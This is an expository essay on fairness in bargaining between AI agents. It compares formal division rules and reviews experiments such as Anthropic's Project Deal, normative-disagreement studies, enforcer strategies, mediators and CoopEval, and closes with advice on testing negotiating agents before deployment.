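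Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, negotiated for every employee. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. Employees exchanged goods only for the deals in one of the all-Opus runs, where the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The deals between Opus and Haiku were never carried out, but employees did not know which run was real until the end.

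For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are substantial relative to the median price of $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65 and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Anthropic notes that the estimates may be too high if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities. They also don't measure how the surplus was divided, since that depends on how much each person valued the item.

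In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively made little difference. Sellers who gave this instruction got about $6 more per item, but mostly because they had asked for higher prices in their interviews. This is consistent with the large effect of patience in Liang and Xu's experiment, because their prompts changed the payoffs that the agent was trying to maximise, while most of the instructions in Project Deal changed only its manner.

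The employees hardly noticed which model had represented them. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one of the mixed runs and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A student facing an extortioner saw the score after every round and could refuse to cooperate, but someone whose agent pays $2.45 too much for a used item has no such comparison, and so no reason to complain or change agents.

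## What counts as a fair split

Calling a split fair requires a baseline for measuring each agent's gain and a rule for dividing the gains. Suppose A and B can share 100 if they agree. If they don't, A gets nothing and B gets 40 from a deal with someone else. Splitting the 100 equally gives each agent 50, but A gains 50 by agreeing while B gains only 10. Splitting the total gain of 60 equally gives A 30 and B 70.

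### Baselines and threats

The leader's share of the gains can depend heavily on the baseline. In the earlier price example, the leading firm took 47% of the gains above the firms' security levels, but only 14% of the gains above what they would have earned if neither had led.

A threat can change the baseline. Suppose A could wreck B's other deal but would lose 10 by doing so. If talks failed and A did this, A would end up with −10 and B with 0. Equal gains over this new baseline give A 45 and B 55, so A is 15 better off than before and never has to carry out the threat. The threat helps A as long as A would lose less from carrying it out than the 40 B would lose.

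A rule that ignores threats may be hard to apply, because A can hold out for what it expects to win by threatening. But a rule that counts threats rewards A for its ability to do harm and gives other agents a reason to seek the same ability. One compromise is to count only what each agent would have if the two had never met. B's other deal would then count in full, even though A could wreck it.

The security level is the payoff an agent can guarantee itself even if the other agent tries to minimise it, so it gives threats their full weight. This makes it the right baseline for calculating how much a leader can take, but a weaker one for judging whether the leader should take that much.

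### Four rules

Let V₁ and V₂ be the agents' payoffs from an agreement, and d₁ and d₂ their payoffs without one.

| Rule | Outcome it picks | Principle |
|---|---|---|
| **Nash** | the largest product (V₁ − d₁) × (V₂ − d₂) | neither the units of payoff nor unchosen options should matter |
| **Kalai–Smorodinsky** | the best outcome that gives both agents the same fraction of their largest possible gain | agents should give way in proportion to what they could have had |
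| **Egalitarian** | the largest minimum of the two gains | the agent that gains less should gain as much as possible |
| **Utilitarian** | the largest sum V₁ + V₂ | only the total matters |

All four rules are impartial, meaning that it makes no difference which agent is called A, and all pick Pareto-optimal outcomes. Nash proposed the first in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). If the agents can randomise between agreements, it is the only impartial and Pareto-optimal rule whose choice stays the same when the units of an agent's payoff change or when options the rule did not pick are removed. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) replaced the condition about removed options with the condition that better opportunities for an agent should never leave it with less.

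Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule can give different splits even in a simple case. Suppose A and B divide 100 hours of computing time, neither gets anything without a deal, and B can use at most 60 hours. Nash's rule gives them 50 hours each, just as it would if B could use all 100. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each agent the same share of the most it could get, which is 100 hours for A and 60 for B. That share is 62.5%, so A gets 62.5 hours and B gets 37.5. The egalitarian rule also gives them 50 hours each, and under the utilitarian rule any split that uses all 100 hours is equally good.

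Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule can also respond differently to new options. Suppose the agents can choose between three plans, or draw lots between them. The first gives A nothing and B 100, the second gives each agent 75, and the third gives A 100 and B nothing. Nash's rule picks the second. If a fourth plan is added that gives A 100 and B 70, Nash's rule picks that one, so B loses 5 because the agents have an extra option. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule instead picks a lottery between the new plan and the one that gives B 100, so that each agent averages about 77. A defender of Nash's rule could reply that A's payoff rises by a third while B's falls by only a fifteenth.

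The egalitarian and utilitarian rules need a common unit, because they compare one agent's points with the other's. Suppose agents A and B divide $100, and B's developer records B's payoff in cents while A's is recorded in dollars. The egalitarian rule would then give A about $99 and B about $1, and the utilitarian rule would give B everything. Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would still give each agent $50.

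However, Nash's rule can favour the agent that needs the deal less. Suppose A and B are splitting $100. A values every dollar equally, while b dollars are worth √b to B, so B cares most about the first few. Nash's rule gives A $67 and B $33. B would suffer more from going without a deal than from settling for a small share, and the rule reflects this weakness. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1950) derives the rule both from axioms and from a model of the negotiation itself. The split in Rubinstein's model of alternating offers also approaches Nash's as both agents become very patient. Nash's rule is therefore partly a prediction of what self-interested bargainers will accept, and it takes their bargaining power as given.

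The usual prisoner's dilemma and chicken are symmetric games, and all four rules give each agent 3 in both. The committed leader's split is different in both games.

### Why equality is not enough

When both agents defect, their payoffs are equal. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), six language models played a ten-round dilemma against copies of themselves. The paper plots payoff equality against total payoff for 12,000 pairs, and the plot is V-shaped. Equality is high among pairs that earned little because both agents defected. It falls where one agent exploited the other and rises again among pairs that cooperated.

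The shape comes largely from the game, because two agents that make the same move earn the same. The final gap therefore depends only on how many more times one agent exploited the other than it was exploited itself. In 31.9% of pairs there was no gap. A pair can finish even by always defecting, always cooperating, or taking turns exploiting each other.

An equality score can also stay the same when behaviour changes greatly. Han and colleagues multiplied all the payoffs by factors from 0.01 to 1,000, which leaves the incentives unchanged. Grok 4.20 cooperated in 27% of rounds at the smallest scale and in 91% when the payoffs were doubled. Yet across all the pairs, inequality was not associated with the scale.

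The product from Nash's rule is more informative. The table applies it to the usual dilemma, with gains measured above the security level of 1.

| Outcome | Payoffs | Gap | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| both always defect | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| both always cooperate | 3, 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Row defects in half the rounds | 4, 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| the leader's best commitment | 4.33, 1 | 3.33 | 0 |

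The product is zero both when there is no surplus and when one agent takes the whole surplus. One has to report the total gain and each agent's share to tell these cases apart.

Equality also depends on what one counts. In the production game that Yao and colleagues gave to Gemini, similar firms produced equal amounts, but equal production does not mean equal earnings if firm 1 values a unit at 15 and firm 2 at 12:

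| | Firm 1 earns | Firm 2 earns |
|---|---|---|
| equal production | 27.8 | 17.7 |
| equal earnings | 21.7 | 21.7 |
| highest total | 56.3 | 0 |
| no cooperation | 36 | 9 |

Each of the first three outcomes leaves one firm worse off than it would be without cooperation. For the highest total, firm 1 produces everything, so firm 2 would agree only if firm 1 paid it to stay out. But both firms could gain without a payment if firm 1 produced 5 and firm 2 produced 2.5, which would earn them 37.5 and 11.3. When their valuations differed widely, Gemini's agents switched to best responses, but a similarly unequal arrangement would have earned them more.

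The agents also needed information about each other to show restraint. When Yao and colleagues revealed only the total production in games with more than two agents, the agents behaved erratically, even though the total is all an agent needs to work out its own payoff. Yao and colleagues take this as a sign of a built-in notion of fairness, but the agents may have failed to use the total.

### Agents with different ideas of fairness

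Two agents can both aim for a fair outcome and still fail to cooperate because their developers chose different rules for what counts as fair. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, call this *normative disagreement*. They consider agents that have different developers and meet only after training.

In *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, an earlier draft of the same project, Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues compare such agents to a house buyer in an essay by the economist Thomas Schelling. The buyer has authority to spend at most $16,000. If the seller knows this, the buyer gets the house at that price, but if the seller is equally bound to ask for $19,000, there is no sale. Training an agent on a single rule of fairness can bind it in the same way.

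Their main test is a version of Bach or Stravinsky, a game in which two people want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers.

| | Player 2 picks Bach | Player 2 picks Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 picks Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 picks Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both players get 0 when they go to different concerts, the utilitarian rule selects Bach, which has the highest total, and the egalitarian rule selects Stravinsky. Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule both select a fair coin toss between the two concerts, which gives the players 3 and 1.5 on average. All of these are reasonable answers, but impartial rules exclude some outcomes. If one equilibrium gave the players 15 and 10 and another gave them 1 and 11, no impartial rule would select the second, even though player 2 prefers it.

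Stastny and colleagues trained some agents with LOLA, which has no explicit rule of fairness. They trained others with a variant of approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), which does. An amTFT agent learns one strategy that maximises a chosen measure of welfare and another that punishes its partner. It switches to punishment when it detects that the partner has defected. Some of these agents maximised the total payoff, and others maximised the total minus a penalty for inequality. The draft gives these averages over 40 runs of the repeated game:

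| Pair | Player 1 earns | Player 2 earns |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA agents from the same run | 2.69 | 1.34 |
| LOLA agents from different runs | 1.30 | 0.70 |
| amTFT, both maximise the total, different runs | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| amTFT, both penalise inequality, different runs | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| amTFT, one of each | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Most LOLA pairs that trained together settled on Bach, on Stravinsky or on alternating between them. Agents from different runs had often learned different arrangements, and when paired they earned on average no more than they could have guaranteed themselves by randomising (1.33 for player 1 and 0.67 for player 2). In the prisoner's dilemma, which has only one obvious way to cooperate, LOLA agents from different runs did cooperate.

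The amTFT agents with different rules earned nothing, whichever player had which rule. In one of the two arrangements, each agent insisted on the concert that the other preferred, so selfishness did not cause their failure. The agents did not treat the mismatch as defection and had no other way to respond to it, so it never ended.

In a second game, two agents collect coins on a grid. Some coins require both agents and benefit one of them more, while others go to a single agent. A score of 0 means cooperation failed, and 1 is the best possible result under one of the two rules, maximising the total or penalising inequality. When the first agent maximised the total and the second penalised inequality, they scored 0.12, but with the rules swapped they scored 0.92. This is probably because an agent that maximises the total treats its partner's collecting of solo coins as defection and punishes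 it, while a partner that maximises the total doesn't go after those coins.

As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues gave each agent a list of acceptable rules. If an agent's partner seems to be following a different rule, the agent picks again at random from its own list. It punishes only what it judges to be real defection. In the worst pairing of the coin game, letting one agent accept both rules raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent accepted both. In Bach or Stravinsky, coordination failed only when the two lists had no rule in common.

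The drawback is that a partner can exploit this flexibility. In the draft's version, Stastny and colleagues let the agents announce their lists and then drew a rule at random from those they shared:

| | Player 2 accepts both rules | Player 2 insists on low inequality |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 accepts both rules** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **Player 1 insists on the highest total** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

This is another game of chicken, so an agent that can commit to its favourite rule becomes the leader.

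Better training cannot remove this problem. Player 1 cannot earn more than 2 if player 2's strategy makes Stravinsky an equilibrium, and player 2 cannot earn more than 1 if player 1's strategy makes Bach an equilibrium. To do better against many different partners, an agent has to give up its equilibrium strategy, which leaves it open to exploitation.

These agents knew each other's payoffs and chose between two rules that the researchers had written. Stastny and colleagues suggested training agents to discuss which principle to use. Language models can at least hold such a discussion, but many tests of them would not reveal disagreement about what is fair. For example, Han and colleagues never paired two different models. The Gemma agents that nearly always agreed on how to share a road were copies of one model, given the same instruction to be fair.

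### Whose payoffs count

The rules discussed so far divide the agents' own scores. In *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, Clifton and Riché treat learning agents as representatives of people and leave those people to choose the rule, which they regard as an ethical judgement. If the people agree on a rule in advance, their agents can use it to choose between equilibria even in an environment that is still unknown, although several outcomes may tie under the rule.

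An agent's score can be a poor measure of what its owner gains. Researchers trained a buyer agent to bargain harder and gave it a reward of 0 whenever a deal failed, whether or not its owner urgently needed the product. Two agents with equal scores can therefore benefit their owners very unequally.

People outside the agreement may also lose. Suppose two sellers with no costs face one buyer who values their product at 90. If only the sellers' payoffs count, an even split at a price of 90 satisfies all four rules, giving each seller 45 and the buyer nothing. If the buyer counts as a third party, Nash's rule and the egalitarian rule both set the price at 60, so that each of the three gains 30. Under the utilitarian rule, every price up to 90 is equally good, because the price only moves money between them. Someone who takes the competitive price as the baseline would object even to 60. The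 pricing algorithms that raised both sellers' profits without threats pose the same problem, because dividing the profits equally between the sellers does not help the buyer.

### When a larger share may be fair

Leading can help the follower too. In Bach or Stravinsky, LOLA agents from different runs earned 1.30 and 0.70. If player 1 had led, they would have earned 4 and 1, and if player 2 had led, 2 and 2. Both players would have been better off in either case.

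This argument is weaker for Chicken. Compared with both drivers tossing a coin, having a leader raises the total payoff by 0.5 but lowers the follower's by 0.75. The drivers could also coordinate without a permanent leader by taking turns to dare.

A larger share can also compensate an agent for a cost or a risk. Suppose A can spend 30 on a project that succeeds half the time and then earns 100, but only if B helps at the end. If they split the 100 equally, A would receive 25 on average, less than it spent, so it would not start. If A gets 80 and B gets 20, each gains 10 on average after subtracting A's spending. Someone who saw only the successful projects would think A was taking four fifths of the surplus.

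This argument does not justify the leader's share in chicken. A driver who becomes the leader by learning slowly gives up nothing to create the surplus. A driver who commits to daring risks a crash, but imposes the same risk on the other driver, and the surplus would be larger if neither dared.

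## Ways to prevent a lopsided split

Either agent can try to prevent a lopsided split through its choice of strategy. The operator of the platform where the agents meet, an institution that enforces agreements, or a regulator can also intervene. They need different powers and information, and several of the remedies waste surplus when they fail.

### One agent ties the payoffs together

In a long game of the prisoner's dilemma, a tit-for-tat agent and its partner each defect alone in about the same number of rounds, so their average payoffs are equal whatever the partner does. A selfish partner can therefore raise its own payoff only by raising both, and it does best by always cooperating, which gives each agent an average of 3.

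Copying the partner's last move, as Littman and Stone's Godfather strategy does, has the same effect in chicken, because the partner then does best if both drivers yield.

In *Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games* (2025), McAvoy, Sehwag and colleagues show how an agent can learn to tie the payoffs together when the right rule is less obvious, including in games whose payoffs change from round to round. They call such an agent an *enforcer*. It needs a strategy and a function ψ (the Greek letter psi) that gives a number for each of its actions x in each situation s. The expected payoffs are equal if every possible round satisfies

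r₁ − r₂ = ψ(s, x) − δ · E[ψ(s′, x′)] − (1 − δ) · E[ψ(s₀, x₀)]

Here r₁ and r₂ are the enforcer's and the partner's payoffs in that round, δ is the probability that the game continues, and E is the expected value. The symbols s′ and x′ refer to the next round, and s₀ and x₀ to the first. Over a whole game the ψ terms cancel, so the expected difference between the payoffs is zero.

In a very long dilemma, ψ for tit-for-tat is 5 for defecting and 0 for cooperating, and it tracks how far the partner is ahead of the enforcer. When the partner defects alone, it gets 5 more than the enforcer. It keeps that lead while both defect, and loses it by cooperating once while the enforcer defects.

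The enforcer learns with two neural networks, one for the strategy and one for ψ. After each round, it adjusts both to shrink the gap between the two sides of the equation. Each adjustment needs only two consecutive rounds, but the enforcer must observe its partner's payoffs as well as its own. In most tests, McAvoy and colleagues trained it against a series of random partners that did not learn.

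The first test used the dilemma with the usual payoffs, in games that averaged 100 rounds. After 100 partners, the enforcer had in effect rediscovered tit-for-tat. It also succeeded in a game between a red agent and a blue agent, where a red coin and a blue coin appear in alternate rounds. An agent earns 1 for taking either coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. In another game, each agent could give the other a little help or a lot. With a little help, the recipient gained 3 and the helper lost 1. With a lot, the recipient gained 4 and the helper lost 2.5. A little help creates more surplus, and the enforcer made giving a little its partner's best choice.

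A learner may still fail to find its best choice. When McAvoy and colleagues paired the enforcer with a policy-gradient learner in a dilemma where only occasional rounds had any payoff, both agents' average payoffs rose over 100 runs. The learner soon reached mutual cooperation in some runs but made little progress in others, even though the enforcer had already made cooperation the most profitable option.

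McAvoy and colleagues study only games in which the agents are interchangeable, meaning that they may hold different positions at different times but the game favours neither overall. In other games, equal payoffs can be a poor measure of fairness. In the production game with two unequal firms, for instance, equal earnings would leave the stronger firm worse off than if the firms did not cooperate. Dimou and McAvoy also consider sharing in proportion to what each agent's cooperation costs. In the unequal game they study, one agent can sometimes enforce equal payoffs but not proportional ones.

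They also prove that no strategy can guarantee exactly equal payoffs if later rounds count for less. Tit-for-tat comes close when the agents are patient. A partner that always defects gets 5 more than tit-for-tat in the first round and the same after that, so its average lead per round is 0.05 at δ = 0.99 and 1 at δ = 0.8.

The enforcer has to stick to its strategy and rely on its partner to find the better outcome. Suppose a driver in the game of chicken has committed to daring. A driver that copies it will dare too, and both will earn 1. If the copier yielded instead, it would earn 0.5 more and the committed driver would earn 2.5 more.

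### The follower refuses

A refusal like this pays only if the leader then asks for less. Chen and Fu's *unbending* strategies give an extortioner a reason to do so, because it loses by demanding more. A generous strategy can have this property. Suppose the follower's chance of cooperating depends on the last round as follows:

| Last round | Follower cooperates next with probability |
|---|---|
| both cooperated | 1 |
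| only the follower cooperated | 0.3 |
| only the extortioner cooperated | 0.8 |
| both defected | 0.2 |

By the same algebra that makes extortion work, this strategy keeps the follower's shortfall from 3 at twice the extortioner's shortfall. Combining that relation with the extortioner's own gives both average payoffs:

| Extortion factor χ | Payoffs if the follower always cooperates (extortioner, follower) | Payoffs if the follower is unbending (extortioner, follower) |
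|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| 3 | 3.73, 1.91 | 2.20, 1.40 |
| 10 | 4.13, 1.31 | 2.05, 1.11 |

The extortioner facing the unbending follower earns most when χ is 1, which splits the payoff equally. The follower in effect becomes the leader, because its strategy is fixed and the extortioner has to adapt.

If the extortioner keeps χ at 3, however, the follower loses 0.51 per round by being unbending, and the total surplus falls from 3.64 to 1.60. Some extortioners do refuse to give in, as those playing for a bonus did in Becks and Milinski's experiment. An unbending follower also gives up its security level, since its strategy earns only 0.78 per round against a player who always defects.

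The ultimatum game shows how persistent a refusal may have to be. *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game* (Mandal, Patra and Chakraborty, 2026) studies a repeated version with only two possible offers, half of the total or a small amount (5% in the simulations). The offerer makes its offer and the accepter states its demand at the same time, and both get nothing if the offer is below the demand. In a single round, low offers and low demands are evolutionarily stable and fair ones are not.

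Suppose an accepter demands half in the first round and then copies the offerer, and so accepts 5% after a low offer. An offerer that always makes low offers gets nothing in the first round and 95% in every later one. With a discount factor of δ, it averages 0.95δ, compared with 0.5 for a fair offerer. Low offers therefore earn more than fair ones once δ exceeds about 0.53, which corresponds to an expected game length of just over two rounds. Against an accepter that demands half in every round, low offers never earn anything. Mandal and colleagues find that in longer games only this firm accepter, paired with an offerer that copies the accepter's last demand, can resist a small group of players who always make and accept low offers.

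But firmness can be hard to maintain in a population. When all offers are fair, firm accepters earn the same as copying ones. If a low offerer appears, the copying accepter gets 5% from the second round onwards, while the firm one gets nothing. Mandal and colleagues find that even the firm pairing cannot keep out low offerers that arrive together with copying accepters. In their simulations with strong selection, fairness was more common at a δ of 0.3 than at 0.9, so meeting the same partner more often did not make the split fairer. Each rejection also wastes the whole amount, although the offerer bears most of the loss.

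A follower could instead use a no-swap-regret algorithm, but that only stops the leader from getting more than its Stackelberg value, which in the game of chicken already includes the whole surplus.

### The platform decides who leads

Where leading is an advantage, a platform can share it between the agents. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Dodwadmath and Maghsudi, 2025) compares several ways of doing this and proposes a *mediator*, an additional learning program that picks the leader in each round. The mediator learns to make the lowest of the agents' total payoffs as high as possible, while each agent learns to maximise only its own.

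One test is a version of chicken in which the leader can also brake. The leader gets 7 and the follower 2 if the leader drives straight, and each gets 6 if the leader brakes. With two agents and four rounds, the totals are:

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| agent 1 always leads and drives straight | 28 | 8 |
| the agents take turns leading and drive straight | 18 | 18 |
| every leader brakes | 24 | 24 |

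Taking turns makes the totals equal but leaves each agent 6 points short of what braking would give it. The mediator therefore has to give leaders a reason to brake. It tracks what each agent has earned and can reward a fair leader with another turn. In the last round it has no more turns to offer, so it threatens to transfer points between the agents if the leader acts unfairly.

Dodwadmath and Maghsudi tested games with two and four agents, using five training runs for each. The mediator achieved the fairest possible result in chicken. It came close in a dilemma where the leader gets 2 and the follower 1 if the leader cooperates, or 3 and −2 if the leader defects. That game is harder because agents have to share the lead and cooperate when they have it. A fixed selfish leader produced the most unequal results. Letting agents vote for a leader gave erratic results, because selfish agents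 often failed to agree.

In another game, the leader chooses which items the agents collect together. Some items give the leader 5 and the follower 1, while others give both 4. When only one of the two agents was tempted by the unequal items on offer, making the other agent the leader was enough to get them to choose the equal items. When both were tempted, only the mediator with all its incentives consistently achieved this.

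The followers in these experiments always choose what gives them the highest payoff in the current round, so they cannot refuse an unfair leader in the hope of a better outcome later. The mediator also has to see everyone's payoffs and be able to transfer points. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi note that they did not study games in which the follower has the advantage. In the price example, where the follower earned more, another turn as leader would be little reward. Assigning turns also does not address cases where an agent becomes the leader by learning slowly rather than by being given the role.

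A platform can also intervene without choosing a leader. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, give an example in which two firms choose a communication format for their negotiating agents. If both choose ordinary language, the first firm earns 5 and the second earns 3. If both choose a structured format, these earnings are reversed. If the formats differ, each firm loses 2. The firms may settle on either format, or they may both randomise and earn less than 1 each on average. If the platform instead tosses a coin to pick a format and recommends it to both, each firm averages 4, and neither gains by ignoring the recommendation if the other follows it.

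In chicken, flipping a coin to decide who dares would similarly give each driver 2.5 on average. But this works only if neither driver has already committed. If one is known to dare whatever the coin shows, the other's best response is still to yield.

Some interventions raise the total payoff but make the split less equal. In the same example, the platform could promise the first firm a bonus of 6 whenever it chooses language and the other firm chooses the structured format. The first firm would then always choose language and the second would do the same, so the platform would never have to pay. The total would be as high as possible, but the first firm would get 5 and the second 3. In another of Madmon and Tennenholtz's examples, banning a tool that gives one firm bargaining power raises the total from 7.80 to 8.47. Each firm earns 3.90 before the ban, but afterwards one earns 4.62 and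 the other 3.85.

### An institution enforces agreements

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compare four kinds of arrangement that can make cooperation worthwhile for selfish agents:

- *Repetition* lets the same agents meet again and see each other's recent moves.
- *Reputation* gives an agent new partners each round but shows it their past behaviour. An extended version also shows how their earlier partners had behaved.
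- *Mediation* lets an agent hand its move to a third party with a public plan, such as cooperating only if everyone has delegated.
- *Contracts* let the agents agree on payments to each other that depend on their actions.

The experiments covered six language model set-ups, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and the older GPT-4o, in four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a trust game, a three-player game about contributing to a public good, and the traveller's dilemma, in which players try to undercut each other slightly. Each model was instructed to maximise its own points. The models themselves proposed and voted on the terms for mediation and contracts.

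The table shows average scores over all match-ups, where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| | Average | Lowest-scoring model | Highest-scoring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No arrangement** | 0.07 | −0.13 | 0.14 |
| **Repetition** | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| **Reputation** | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| **Extended reputation** | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| **Mediation** | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.87 |
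| **Contracts** | 0.80 | 0.45 | 1.14 |

Contracts and mediation had the highest average scores but also the largest gaps between models. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while GPT-4o scored 0.45. Repetition had a lower average but much smaller gaps between models. These scores do not measure how any particular pair divided its gains, and some are imprecise because each match-up ran only three times (Claude's score under contracts was 0.56 ± 0.29).

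Tewolde and colleagues then simulated a population in which models that earn more gradually replace those that earn less. The average score rose to almost 1 under repetition, mediation and contracts. Part of this improvement came from weaker models disappearing, which would not help a person whose agent was one of them. GPT-4o scored only 0.37 against the final population under contracts.

A contract can divide the gains from cooperation in very different ways. In an example from Tewolde and colleagues, player 1 can take 1 for itself or choose an action that gives player 2 a payoff of 10 and itself nothing. If player 2 promises to pay 5 for the second action, both get 5. But player 1 would also gain from a payment of 1.01, which would leave player 2 with 8.99, nearly all of the 9 that cooperation adds to their combined payoff. If player 2 can make a single final offer, it has no selfish reason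 to pay more.

In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) prove a general version of this point. They consider devices that choose a player's action based on which device the other player has chosen. For example, each player in a dilemma might hire a lawyer. A flexible lawyer cooperates if the other side has also hired a flexible lawyer, and otherwise defects. If both players hire flexible lawyers, they cooperate even though they meet only once, and neither gains by switching to a tough lawyer or playing without a lawyer.

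The theorem guarantees that every two-player game with finitely many actions has a set of voluntary commitment devices whose equilibria include every feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each player at least its security level. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two players can fight or give way. Each gets 2 if both fight and nothing if both give way. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. Suitable devices can support an average of 5 each, by making each player give way half the time while the other fights, but they can also support 8 and 2. To coordinate, the devices need a lottery that neither player can rig.

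In the usual dilemma, commitment devices can therefore support either 3 for each player or 4.33 for the leader and 1 for the follower. They make cooperation possible but don't ensure that it is fair. The players still have to agree on which devices to use, and a player that can commit first will prefer the ones that favour it. If both players insist on devices that favour them, they can end up with nothing, like the two agents that insisted on different rules of fairness.

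Even an equal split between the players can harm others. Kalai and colleagues note that if all sellers promise to match their competitors' prices, charging the monopoly price becomes each seller's best strategy. An institution that enforced such promises would protect the sellers from each other at the buyers' expense.

### A regulator chooses the rules

A regulator can choose market rules with fairness in mind, but firms may influence that choice. Suppose a regulator picks whichever of two sets of rules gives the worse-off firm more. Firm A then releases a new negotiating agent that anyone may use. The table gives firm A's payoff first and firm B's second.

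| | Before the release | After the release |
|---|---|---|
| **Rules 1** | 5, 5 | 8, 1 (firm A uses the new agent) |
| **Rules 2** | 6, 4 | 6, 4 (nobody uses the new agent) |

Before firm A releases the new agent, the regulator chooses rules 1. After the release, firm B would earn only 1 under those rules, so the regulator switches to rules 2. Firm A then earns 6 instead of 5 and firm B earns 4 instead of 5, although nobody uses the new agent. This is the *Poisoned Apple effect*, in which a firm gains by releasing a technology that nobody uses, because the release changes the regulator's choice. The example shows that the effect is possible but doesn't show how common it is.

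Firm A is the leader and the regulator is the follower. The regulator responds predictably to whatever technology is available, so firm A can choose what to release with that response in mind.

The regulator could keep rules 1 and ban the new agent, but Madmon and Tennenholtz warn that bans on legitimate tools can hold back innovation and encourage firms to find ways around them. It could instead charge firm A more than 3 for using the agent under rules 1. Firm A would then earn less than 5 by using it, so the regulator could keep rules 1 without ever having to collect the charge. For either response, the regulator must work out what a technology would do if firms used it, because it could not learn this by looking at which technologies they actually use.

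### Tests before deployment

To find out whether its agent produces lopsided splits, a developer should test it in both roles and against stronger and weaker partners. Suppose model A sells to model B and takes 70% of the surplus. Model A may be the better negotiator, or sellers may have an advantage. If model B then sells to model A and each gets 50%, model A and sellers have both averaged 60%, so both explanations contribute. Tests between copies of one model cannot reveal an advantage over other models. The developer should also include partners that refuse unequal offers, and report how much surplus is lost when neither side gives way.

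The developer also needs to state the baseline, since a reported share is hard to interpret without it. The baseline should include any deal each side could have made elsewhere, and the report should give the total surplus as well as each agent's share.

Finally, someone has to check what the people the agents represented actually gained. Asking them whether a deal was fair may not be enough, because the people in Anthropic's Project Deal hardly noticed when a weaker model had represented them. Anthropic could see the difference because it had run the same market several times with different models. A developer could likewise have a stronger agent repeat a sample of negotiations for the same people and compare the results. To measure each person's share of the surplus, it would also need to know how much they valued what they bought or sold. If two agents set a price that someone else pays,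 the developer should count that person's losses too.
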